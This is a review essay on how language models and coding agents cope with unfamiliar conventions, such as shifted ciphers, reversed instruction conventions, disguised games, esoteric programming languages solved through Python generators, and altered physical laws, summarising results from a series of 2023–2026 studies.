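In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes the training objective should produce. One of their test cases was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode but is over a hundred times rarer in internet text.

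GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, the model produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English and roughly similar in form to the correct sentence. Similarly, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

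The rarity of the answer mattered as well as the rarity of the task. With a shift of 13 throughout, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is the prior, the probability that the model gives to the answer without the coded message. The prior matters because a neural network estimates the first factor imperfectly. If the estimate were perfect, the prior would make no difference, because only one answer fits the message and the first factor would be zero for all the others. Suppose the model's estimate of the first factor is ten times higher for the right answer than for a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more likely as English. The product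 is then ten times higher for the wrong answer.

This second effect may matter more for strange objectives than the first, because a user can explain an unfamiliar rule in the prompt. But the right plan for an objective that nobody has held may be a sequence of actions that nobody would normally write down, and a model with a strong prior towards ordinary plans would tend to drift back to an ordinary one. Heylighen's argument about relevance implies much the same drift. Models can drift this way even on ciphers, which have a single right answer and a simple procedure for finding it.

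### Models trained to reason

GPT-4 is now several generations old and predates the models trained to reason at length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. It had largely closed the gap between rare and common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, against 100 per cent for first letters.

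Scores that close to the maximum could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12, but only when the hidden text was improbable. The probability of the answer still had a large effect, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47 per cent for the least likely texts to 92 per cent for the most likely.

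Part of the gap had become a difference in how much reasoning the model used. On the acronyms and ciphers, o1-preview used far more reasoning tokens for the rare version than for the common one, even where its accuracy was the same, so the answers alone would have shown no gap in those cases. McCoy and colleagues suggest that adding a component that runs Python code might help. For ciphers it clearly should, since a program that shifts letters works the same way for a shift of 12 as for a shift of 13.

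Later work separates a changed condition that the prompt states from one that the model has to infer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in the causal sense, asking what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and doubles the result, and an input of 3 gave 16. To say what an input of 4 would have given, a model must work out that the hidden number is 5, then rerun the program to get 18. In an easier version, the prompt gives the hidden number. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the easier version with code, but scored below half when they had to infer the hidden value.

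The programs followed ordinary rules, so this isn't a repeat of the base-9 test. But it suggests that by 2025 reasoning models no longer had much trouble with a clearly stated change in conditions, at least in code, and found it harder to work out what the conditions were.

Training with rewards doesn't guarantee this flexibility. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models with rewards for correct answers. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 74.0 per cent whether it had trained on separate problems or on the test problems themselves. By the usual standard, it had generalised fully. Yet models trained this way struggled with counterfactual versions of problems. Models this small are poor guides to the best current ones, but the result shows that a model can score well on new problems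 of a familiar kind and still depend on the usual conditions.

### Instructions that go against habit

A model's habits can also get in the way when the task requires no unfamiliar reasoning. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, listed the conventions that annotators follow when they write sample answers for post-training, such as organising advice into lists and commenting code. They then reversed these conventions to obtain eight kinds of instruction, and wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows scores in per cent on the English questions for OpenAI's o3, which came first overall, and for two versions of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, one of which reasons at length before it answers:

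| Kind of instruction | Example | o3 | Qwen3, direct | Qwen3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a faulty question | Choose the total from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519 when it is really 1520 | 57 | 35 | 6 |
| Include deliberate flaws | Write three sentences with one, two and three typing errors | 88 | 36 | 57 |
| Leave out comments | Write a database command with no comments or explanation | 83 | 85 | 80 |
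| Avoid the usual layout | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68 | 22 | 58 |
| Give wrong answers on purpose | Answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right | 79 | 22 | 58 |
| Resist a familiar puzzle | Say how far two people run on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 71 | 47 | 40 |
| Follow a change of mind | Ignore several withdrawn questions and answer only the last | 85 | 59 | 65 |
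| Accept a false text | Name the author of a novel according to a passage that gets it wrong | 82 | 52 | 69 |
| All questions | | 76 | 40 | 54 |

None of this is intellectually demanding, and many of the errors look more like reluctance than inability. One question described a cup that weighs 150 grams full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. Claude Opus 4 correctly worked out that the empty cup weighs 75 grams. But the answer choices were 25, 35, 45 and 55, so it chose 45 as a reasonable middle value.

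Zhang and colleagues also drew up to 32 answers from each of five models and kept the best. Four of the five then scored close to 90 per cent or higher. Such scores are unlikely in ordinary use, because picking the best answer requires a judge who already knows what a good one looks like. But they show that the models could usually produce a suitable response and often failed to on the first attempt.

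They attribute the failures to post-training, in particular to sample answers that follow an idealised format. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't test a model that had only been pretrained. Some indirect evidence supports them. People's writing is full of typos, uncommented code and badly set questions, so pretraining seems unlikely to teach a model to avoid them. The two Qwen3 versions, which differ mainly in their post-training, also score 14 points apart overall.

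For other kinds of instruction, pretraining is at least as plausible a cause as post-training. Puzzles that mention two speeds nearly always require some arithmetic with them, in textbooks as much as in post-training data. The reasoning version of Qwen3, however, did much worse than the direct one at noticing that a question had no correct option (6 per cent against 35). Training on problems with known answers might well encourage a model to pick one of the options regardless, though nobody has isolated that cause here. Whether a limit comes from pretraining or post-training matters for arbitrary goals because a developer can change post-training fairly easily, while a limit from pretraining is harder to fix.

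### A renamed game and a changed rule

A more recent experiment found much smaller effects. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe. In one version, two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are written in a square with rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, the three in every row, column and diagonal add up to 15, and no other three do. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking a square, and the same moves are good in both games. A second version adds 5 to every number and makes the winning total 30. A third turns the original number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps.

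Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how often the model chose one of the best moves, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. GPT-5.4 chose a best move 98 per cent of the time in ordinary tic-tac-toe and at least 99 per cent of the time in all three number versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro never made a mistake in any of them. Several smaller models also did about as well, or slightly better, when the game was disguised, but two of them did worse with the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite dropping from 96 to 70 per cent and Qwen 3.5 from 95 to 72.

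The models may have recognised the game. Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92 per cent of its reasoning summaries for the plain number game. With 5 added, it named the game in only 26 per cent but still chose a best move 99 per cent of the time. Rada and Lisý take this as evidence that it was reasoning about the position and not recalling stored moves. They acknowledge that a model can recognise a game without naming it, so the percentages are minimums for recognition. The river story, where the same model named the game least often and played worst, fits the recall explanation better. As with o1-preview, the disguise also increased the work required. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and about 3,600 in the story.

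Familiarity did not guarantee good play either. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight GLM-5.2 lost all ten of their games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program of moderate strength. Any explanation of competence based on training data has to allow for tasks that are well known but still difficult for these models.

Even apart from the difference between the models, the tic-tac-toe result does not refute Wu and colleagues, because renaming a task is different from changing its rules. A renamed task has the same structure as the original, so a model can translate it into familiar terms, solve it and translate the answer back. Changing a rule changes which answers are right. If someone renames the chess knight a lantern, what has been written about knights still applies to lanterns. If someone swaps the knights and bishops at the start of the game, the player must work out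 again what each piece can do. White can no longer open by moving a knight from b1 to c3, for example, because b1 now holds a bishop. Books of openings are no help, although the pieces move exactly as before.

Base 9 is somewhere between the two. A model can convert 27 and 62 to 25 and 56 in base 10, add them to get 81, and convert that back to 100, but each of the three conversions can go wrong. Wu and colleagues think such shortcuts explain why GPT-4 did comparatively well on logic puzzles with false premises (83 per cent, against 99 for true ones). If a puzzle says absurd things about headphones that would be true of dogs, the model can replace "headphones" with "dogs" and solve the original puzzle.

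Translating a task into a familiar one could also help with objectives that aren't represented in human data. For example, matching open doors to left-handed people resembles a shopkeeper's problem of matching stock to demand, so a model that noticed the resemblance could use much of the ordinary advice about managing stock. How much this would help depends on whether the objective has a familiar counterpart, and the disguised game was designed to have an exact one.

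These experiments all change conventions: the number base, the size of a shift, the layout of an answer, or the description of a game. The goal is still to answer correctly or, in the games, to win. Inverse IFEval comes closest to changing the goal when it asks for wrong answers, but the user still wants the model to follow an instruction accurately, and people who write multiple-choice tests often produce wrong answers on purpose. Adding perfectly in base 9 shows that a model can reach a familiar kind of goal under unfamiliar conditions, but not how well it would judge outcomes by a standard nobody has used before.

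## Programming in languages that almost nobody uses

Counting in base 9 changes one convention of arithmetic, whereas an unfamiliar programming language changes nearly every convention of programming at once, even if the problem to solve stays the same. Two studies from 2026 used such languages to test how far models' programming skill extends, and their results seem to contradict each other. In the first, the best models solved every problem in Python but very few in the unfamiliar languages. In the second, one of those models solved nearly all the problems in unfamiliar languages.

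### Easy problems in strange notation

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, ranging from adding two integers to textbook algorithms such as finding the longest rising sequence in a list. They asked five models to solve each problem in five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. All five languages are Turing-complete, so they can express any calculation that Python can.

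As a rough measure of how much of each language the models had seen, Sharma and Chopra counted the projects that programmers had tagged with its name on the code-sharing site GitHub. Python had 684,596, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The last column of the table gives the best result that any model achieved, in per cent:

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects | Best score |
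|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which the computer can follow in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters change each other's values by talking | 11 | 2.5 |

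A small example gives an idea of the difference. In Python, it takes two lines to read two digits typed side by side and print their sum:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

Brainfuck has no variables and no command for adding two numbers. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255. The commands move left or right along the row, raise or lower the current cell by one, read or print a character, and repeat a stretch of the program until a cell reaches zero. A program for the same sum could look like this:

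```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

The program reads the two characters into neighbouring cells, then moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time. Computers store a digit as 48 plus its value, so the total includes an extra 48, which the rest of the program subtracts. If the user types 34, the program prints 7. If the user types 58, it prints an equals sign, because the total is 13 and the equals sign is 13 places after 0 in the character set. A program that can print 13 has to be much longer.

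Each model received documentation for the language, and a solution counted only if it gave exactly the right output on six test inputs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than nine problems, and none solved any outside the 20 easiest. The best results came when the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing its test results.

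Sharma and Chopra report that three worked examples in the prompt added 0.8 percentage points on average, though the scores they list for each model and language imply only about a quarter of a point. By contrast, 16 examples recovered most of GPT-4's loss in base 9. A conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training. Examples seem to help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra contrast their result with *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025), where examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a terse relative of Python, from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent.

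Working in this way, the models mostly couldn't solve the problems even with several attempts. When Sharma and Chopra drew eight programs for each problem and counted it as solved if any of them worked, GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose only from 5.0 to 8.8 per cent. Extra attempts had helped far more in Inverse IFEval, where the models could usually do what the instruction asked.

In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4's most common failure was a valid program that did the wrong thing, often because its position was off by one cell. In Whitespace, no model produced a valid program. Even when the prompt told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models added visible characters, such as formatting marks and an introduction in English. McCoy and colleagues found a similar tendency to produce likely text when they tested models on ciphers.

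Sharma and Chopra concluded from the results, on the *EsoLang-Bench* web page, that models write code from memorised training data rather than by genuine reasoning. They had also tested two coding agents that could run their code with an interpreter. The agents did about twice as well, but the best score, by OpenAI's Codex in Brainfuck, was only 13.8 per cent.

### The same problems with tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra published a much larger test of agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026). They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in a fixed order in one long session, and could keep files between problems. It could run its programs on its own inputs as often as it liked, and submit up to three programs per problem. After each submission, it was told how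 many of the six hidden tests the program passed, but not what the tests were.

The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. For comparison, the last column gives its published score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported faults in widely used Python projects. "GPT-5.4 xhigh" is GPT-5.4 with a very high setting for reasoning effort, as in the first study:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
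|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |

These numbers are stable. Sharma and colleagues repeated every session twice, and no count varied by more than two problems.

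GPT-5.4 had solved at most 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems in the first study, and now it solved 79. The earlier score reflected what the model could do when it had to write the finished Brainfuck program itself, with a handful of chances to correct it, rather than a fixed limit on what it could do in that language.

The comparison with SWE-bench Verified supports the objection that familiar tasks are a biased sample. The six agents' scores span 6.6 points on that test and 88.4 points in the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 beats GPT-5.4 mini at fixing Python projects but solves only about a third as many of the unfamiliar problems. Performance on ordinary software work would have been a poor guide to which agents could cope with a strange language. Some familiar tests separated the agents more, however, with a spread of 33 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets command-line tasks, and 43.5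 on LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests.

### How a Python program writes Brainfuck

The fourth problem is to add two integers. The tests include −50 and −25, which a single Brainfuck cell can't hold directly, and 999 and 1, whose sum has four digits. Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes (one byte per character) by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. Sharma and colleagues call this technique metaprogramming, which means writing a program that writes a program.

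A much simplified generator could begin with two functions:

```
code, here = "", 0

def go(cell):
    global code, here
    code += ">" * (cell - here) + "<" * (here - cell)
    here = cell

def add(source, target):
    global code
    go(source); code += "["
    go(target); code += "+"
    go(source); code += "-]"
```

The first function writes the arrows that lead from the current cell to another and records the new position. The second writes a loop that moves the number in one cell into another. If the program is already at cell 1, `add(1, 0)` produces `[<+>-]`, the same loop as in the short program above. `add(40, 3)` produces a loop with 37 arrows in each direction. Python writes the correct number of arrows, but someone writing that loop by hand could easily miscount, and one missing arrow would make every later step act on the wrong cells.

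From there the agent built up to the full problem:

1. It combined small functions into larger ones, such as copying a cell without emptying it or running a piece of code only if a certain cell isn't zero.
2. It stored each integer as a sign and a row of decimal digits, with one digit to a cell, so that no cell could overflow.
3. It wrote functions that add two such rows column by column with a carry, as children learn to do on paper, and that subtract the smaller from the larger when the signs differ.
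4. It ran the Python program to produce the Brainfuck, and tested the result in the interpreter. If the output was wrong, it corrected the Python and generated the whole program again.

GPT-5.4's generator had much the same structure. Neither agent's instructions recommended the technique. But for Brainfuck, they included a card with short patterns for clearing, moving and copying cells, and a warning that reading and printing numbers causes the most errors.

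Opus saved its functions in a file and used them for later problems. In another session, recorded by Sharma and colleagues under looser rules, it turned to Python as soon as it saw the fourth problem. Its first generator passed only two of the six tests because the sums overflowed and it didn't handle negative numbers, so Opus rewrote it to use digits and signs. Much later, Opus needed the least common multiple of two numbers. It already had code for multiplication and for the greatest common divisor, and planned to combine them, dividing before multiplying to keep the numbers small.

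If transfer is broad, we would expect roughly this pattern in the pigeon task, with a quick recovery from an early failure. But only the stronger agents recovered this way. Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 each solved just four Brainfuck problems.

### Taking the generators away and handing them over

The strongest agents might have solved the problems just as well without generators. To find out, Sharma and colleagues made Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 write the esoteric language directly. In a separate test, they allowed generators but specified which language the agent had to write them in. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

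| How the agent had to work | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Write Brainfuck directly | 27 | 29 |
| Write a generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Write a generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Write a generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |

Performance in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply when agents had to write the code directly. So much of their success depended on generators, which could be written in any language the agent knew well, not just Python. But part of the drop could have come from losing the command line, which the ban on generators also took away. The agents might have used it for other things, such as checking their work with small scripts.

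GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems even when it wrote Brainfuck directly, compared with 5 in the first study. The set-ups differ in several ways, but repeated trials and three submissions probably account for much of this smaller gain.

According to the web summary of *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, the ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents already solved those problems without a generator. But Sharma and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that Opus built an 84-line generator for Whitespace before its first submission, which is hard to reconcile with the summary. They also note that text editors tend to corrupt Whitespace programs, so some of the first study's zeros in that language may be due more to how the models had to deliver their answers than to whether they understood the language.

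Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the technique on to three weaker agents. Some received written advice based on Opus's sessions, which told them to treat Python as a compiler (a program that translates from one language to another), listed the functions they should write, and explained how to store numbers as digits. Others received this advice together with helper code from the stronger agents, but no solutions to any problem. The table shows problems solved out of 80:

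| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini struggled mainly because they couldn't turn the idea into working code, rather than because they lacked the idea. Both did well once somebody else had done that part. The Brainfuck results fit this explanation well. The Befunge-98 results are less clear, because the only helper code was a small simulator for checking programs, and every agent could already run its programs in the real interpreter. It isn't obvious why a second way of checking should have helped GPT-5.4 mini so much.

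Opus also solved more problems when it could run its programs more often, while Haiku stayed near the bottom whether it had three runs per problem or an unlimited number. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so writing more doesn't explain its success.

### Scarce data or awkward languages

These languages are both rare and deliberately awkward. Brainfuck's inventor wanted the smallest possible compiler, and Whitespace was not designed to be easy to use. Models might therefore have scored low in the first study because these languages are hard for anyone, regardless of how much text about them a model has seen.

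Sharma and Chopra answer this objection in an appendix, arguing that difficulty alone doesn't push scores down to single digits. They point out that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found a way to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps than anyone had managed in 56 years. Models also do well in less common languages of ordinary design, such as Rust. They think the most likely causes of the low scores are scarce data and the lack of any commercial reason to train on languages that almost nobody uses, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

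The answer is weaker than it looks. An olympiad proof is hard because of the ideas it requires, whereas adding two integers in Brainfuck requires no new ideas but takes thousands of symbols written without a mistake. A model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Rust is both much more common and much easier to use than Brainfuck, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Chopra themselves describe the exotic syntax as the more important reason the test is hard.

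The results of both studies are also evidence against scarcity as the whole explanation. In the first study, the models did best in Befunge-98 and all scored zero in Whitespace, which has more tagged projects. In the second, five of the six agents did worse in Brainfuck, the most common of the languages, than in Shakespeare, the rarest. How much an agent has to keep track of explains these results better. Brainfuck is also not very obscure. Brown University has asked students to find an esoteric language in which generative AI can't at first write anything both interesting and correct, and according to the instructions, there seems to be enough Brainfuck code around to make the task trivial.

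Models also struggle with rare languages meant for real work, which suggests that scarcity does matter by itself. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for algebraic calculations. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on two of the three sets of tasks. On the third set, which was closer to ordinary symbolic programming, the best model, GLM-5.3, completed 46.9 per cent. Documentation and practice can make up for some of the missing data. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), agents learned the little-known language Cangjie by consulting its documentation and running code, and did better than models given extra training on it.

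To separate the two causes, researchers would need newly invented languages that are equally complex but appear in different amounts in a model's training data. Sharma and Chopra describe an experiment of this kind, and the second paper also proposes inventing a language, but neither study invented one or measured how well people do. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, so a person can solve them, but we don't know how many a typical programmer would solve. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop from 100 to 11 per cent reflects the competence gap, since adding two integers is intrinsically harder in Brainfuck than in Python.

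### A familiar route to an unfamiliar medium

The second study is good evidence that a model can program well in languages that its training barely covered. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems in languages that hardly anyone uses, without further training or a suggested method. It could not have done this with only habits from common languages, because it had to work out how unfamiliar languages behave and produce working programs in them.

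On the other hand, the agents succeeded by using Python. When the two best agents had to write Brainfuck directly, they solved only about a third of the problems. The method was familiar too, because programmers have written about compilers for decades, and storing a number digit by digit is a standard technique. The agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, much as a model can add in base 9 by converting to base 10 and back. On this reading, their skill is still in human-typical tasks, and they found a way to apply it to a task outside that range.

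A human programmer would hardly type 24,500 characters of Brainfuck by hand and would probably write a generator too, so taking a detour is not in itself a weakness. If familiar tools can handle most of an unfamiliar task, that also supports Bostrom's point about shared subgoals. Depending on familiar tools becomes a limitation only when a task can't be done with them.

These tasks offered a very good one. The prompt gave the rules of each language, so agents didn't have to discover them, and they could see within moments what a program did by running it in the interpreter. Most importantly, the problems stayed ordinary. An agent that had to add −50 and −25 already knew the answer was −75, so it could invent its own tests and recognise a wrong result. In the delivery firm example, this corresponds to changing only the plan's notation.

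An agent with a strange final objective might have tools but no such sense of the right answer. It could easily write a Python program to track the numbers of open doors and left-handed people and report the difference, but the program wouldn't determine whether the agent should shut doors or wake people.

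## Discovering rules that contradict what people know

In the programming tests, the agents could read the rules of each language in its documentation. In an unfamiliar world, an agent may have to work out the rules from experience, and some of them may contradict what people have written. Knowledge from human text could then mislead a model that relies on it over the results of its own experiments. Several studies from 2026 tested this with altered scientific laws and games that contradict common sense.

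### Real laws and altered laws

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, gave agents simulated experiments and asked for the law behind them. In one, the agent sets two electric charges and the distance between them, and reads off the force. Each law has an original version and an altered one, with the same inputs and instruments. The laws come from two collections:

- The historical set has 20 classic relations, such as Coulomb's law for electric charges and Kepler's law for the periods of orbits.
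- The temporal set has 24 relations from papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026, too late for the models' training data.

Under the fixed protocol, the agent receives four measurements that the researchers chose in advance. Under the adaptive protocol, it starts with none and requests experiments until it is confident enough in one hypothesis. Before each experiment, it must name at least two hypotheses and state what each predicts.

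The agent then submits a formula, which Zhao and colleagues test on new inputs. Weak success means every prediction falls within a set tolerance. Strict success also requires the formula to match the true one exactly.

Under the fixed protocol, Zhao and colleagues report an average strict success rate of 58.6 per cent on the historical laws and zero on their altered versions. For the recent laws, the averages are 21.3 per cent on the originals and 8.9 per cent on the altered versions. (The scores they list for the nine models average somewhat less, at 52.4 per cent for the original historical laws, 17.0 for the original recent laws and 8.6 for the altered recent laws.) Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior expectations based on familiar laws may keep models from accepting the altered relations.

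### Coulomb's law with three changes

Coulomb's law says that the force between two charges is proportional to each charge and falls with the square of the distance. Zhao and colleagues list three changes to it. They appear to apply all three together, since the experiments they suggest for telling original and altered laws apart usually look for more than one change. The table adds them one at a time:

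| Version | Force is proportional to | Doubling the distance multiplies the force by | Doubling one charge multiplies the force by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | q₁q₂ / r² | 0.25 | 2 |
| New distance exponent | q₁q₂ / r | 0.50 | 2 |
| Result raised to the power 1.2 | (q₁q₂ / r)^1.2 | 0.44 | 2.30 |
| Interaction added | (q₁q₂ / r)^1.2 × a factor that depends on both charges | 0.44 | An amount that depends on the other charge |

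Two measurements at different distances are enough to rule out the original law, because the force falls to 44 per cent when that law predicts 25. Finding the replacement takes far more, since even a plain power law has four unknowns: the overall strength and an exponent for each of the three inputs. Four well-chosen measurements could barely determine those, and none would be left to detect the interaction. So the fixed protocol doesn't provide enough information to establish the altered law, whatever the agent believed beforehand. Four measurements are plenty to find the original law if the agent already knows some physics.

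### Good predictions from inexact formulas

The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better on the altered laws when it could choose its own experiments. Each cell in the table gives its weak success and then its strict success, in per cent:

| Laws | No measurements | Four fixed measurements | Its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 57 / 37 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 63 |
| Historical, altered | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 95 / 2 |
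| Recent, original | 24 / 0 | 90 / 21 | 100 / 19 |
| Recent, altered | 0 / 0 | 42 / 10 | 99 / 17 |

In the last column, GPT-6 Astra predicts the altered laws almost as well as the originals but hardly ever finds the exact formula for an altered historical law. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit polynomials, which can follow almost any smooth curve, instead of looking for a physically motivated relation. This is a real shortcoming in a scientist, but an agent pursuing a goal in the altered world mostly needs accurate predictions. Richens and colleagues require only that a world model be a set of estimates with limited error.

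Altered laws took more experiments to predict than original ones. On the recent laws, most successful runs needed no more than 16 experiments for an original law, and often only three to six. For an altered law they typically needed between nine and 64, and GPT-6 Astra's longest took more than 256. With a limit of eight measurements, GPT-6 Astra predicted 65 per cent of the altered recent laws when the researchers chose the measurements and 31 per cent when it chose them itself. Some weaker models did worse whenever they had to choose their own measurements. GPT-5.6 Terra's strict success rate on the original recent laws, for example, fell from 20.8 to 6.9 per cent.

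Zhao and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the agent sees both formulas and only has to decide which one applies. With no measurements, GPT-6 Astra was right on 98 per cent of the original historical laws and none of the altered ones, so it chose the familiar law by default. With four measurements it was right every time on both, which shows that it readily gave up the familiar law when it had some evidence and was given the alternative formula.

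### Harder formulas or misleading knowledge

The altered laws are clearly harder in form, including those in the recent set. One recent paper gives the temperature at which the mineral davemaoite changes its crystal structure as 533 + 2.4P kelvin, where P is the pressure in gigapascals. The altered version replaces this straight line with a curve that has the same endpoints. At 80 gigapascals, the curve gives about 672 kelvin instead of 725, but an agent that measured only at the endpoints would see no difference.

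Success therefore drops both because the altered formulas are harder and because prior knowledge misleads the models. No model knew the recent laws in advance, since none wrote even one of them exactly without measurements, so much of the drop on those laws probably comes from the harder formulas. Comparing the two sets of laws can't show how much, because Zhao and colleagues altered them differently.

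A better control, which SciGame doesn't include, would present the same altered law under different names. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) does this for 97 ordinary physics problems. It can withhold the description of the set-up, then the meaning of each variable, and finally the names, so that a mass appears only as "var_1", while the equation stays the same. If an agent recovered the altered Coulomb's law more often from three anonymous inputs than from two charges and a distance, the names must have been misleading it. If it did equally badly both ways, the formula was simply hard to find.

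Agents do somewhat better when the alterations to a law are more plausible. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended formulas from current research in scientifically plausible ways. For example, they added a term for the energy that the ground absorbs to a law of earthquake shaking. An agent that found the published formula scored 50 points, and one that also found everything new scored 100. GPT-6 averaged 72.5 and no other model reached 59. A score around 50 is hard to interpret because an agent can earn it without finding anything new. Models may have earned some of those points by recalling the published formulas, although even Claude Opus 5.5, which recalled the most, could reproduce only 44 per cent of them without seeing any data.

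### Nonsense names

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) did vary the names, in a set of text adventures called Hero's Journey. A warrior has to defeat a guardian, and a hidden rule determines the right weapon from the guardian's class and role. In one game, a ranger adds two to the required weapon size and a berserker adds one, so a guardian who is both requires a weapon of size three. The player reads accounts of earlier adventures, which together give enough information to work out the rule. In other games the rule concerns the steps, such as whether to perform a ritual before or after buying the weapon. Some versions use ordinary words and others use nonsense such as "krev_A".

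The names made almost no difference, with one exception. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine success with how few attempts it took. GPT-5.4-mini's score changed by less than 0.02 on both groups of games. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13 higher with nonsense names on the weapon rules, and about the same on the others. Zheng and colleagues had deliberately chosen rules without real-world associations, so ordinary words gave no reliable hint about the answer. Their result shows that strange vocabulary does little harm by itself, but we can't infer from it what happens when a name suggests the wrong law.

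Seven people tried one version of each game. On the weapon rules they averaged 0.68, and the best model overall, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.71. On the rules about steps, people scored 0.60 and the model 0.30. The sample is tiny, and the models were small and limited to 512 tokens per response, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, these models had trouble inferring rules even when no prior knowledge contradicted the rules, and the same difficulty may explain some of the failures on altered laws.

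### How much evidence a strange rule needs

Bayes' rule explains how good knowledge can lead a careful learner astray. Take an office game from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. For two competing rules, Bayes' rule says

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | strange rule) / P(evidence | familiar rule)

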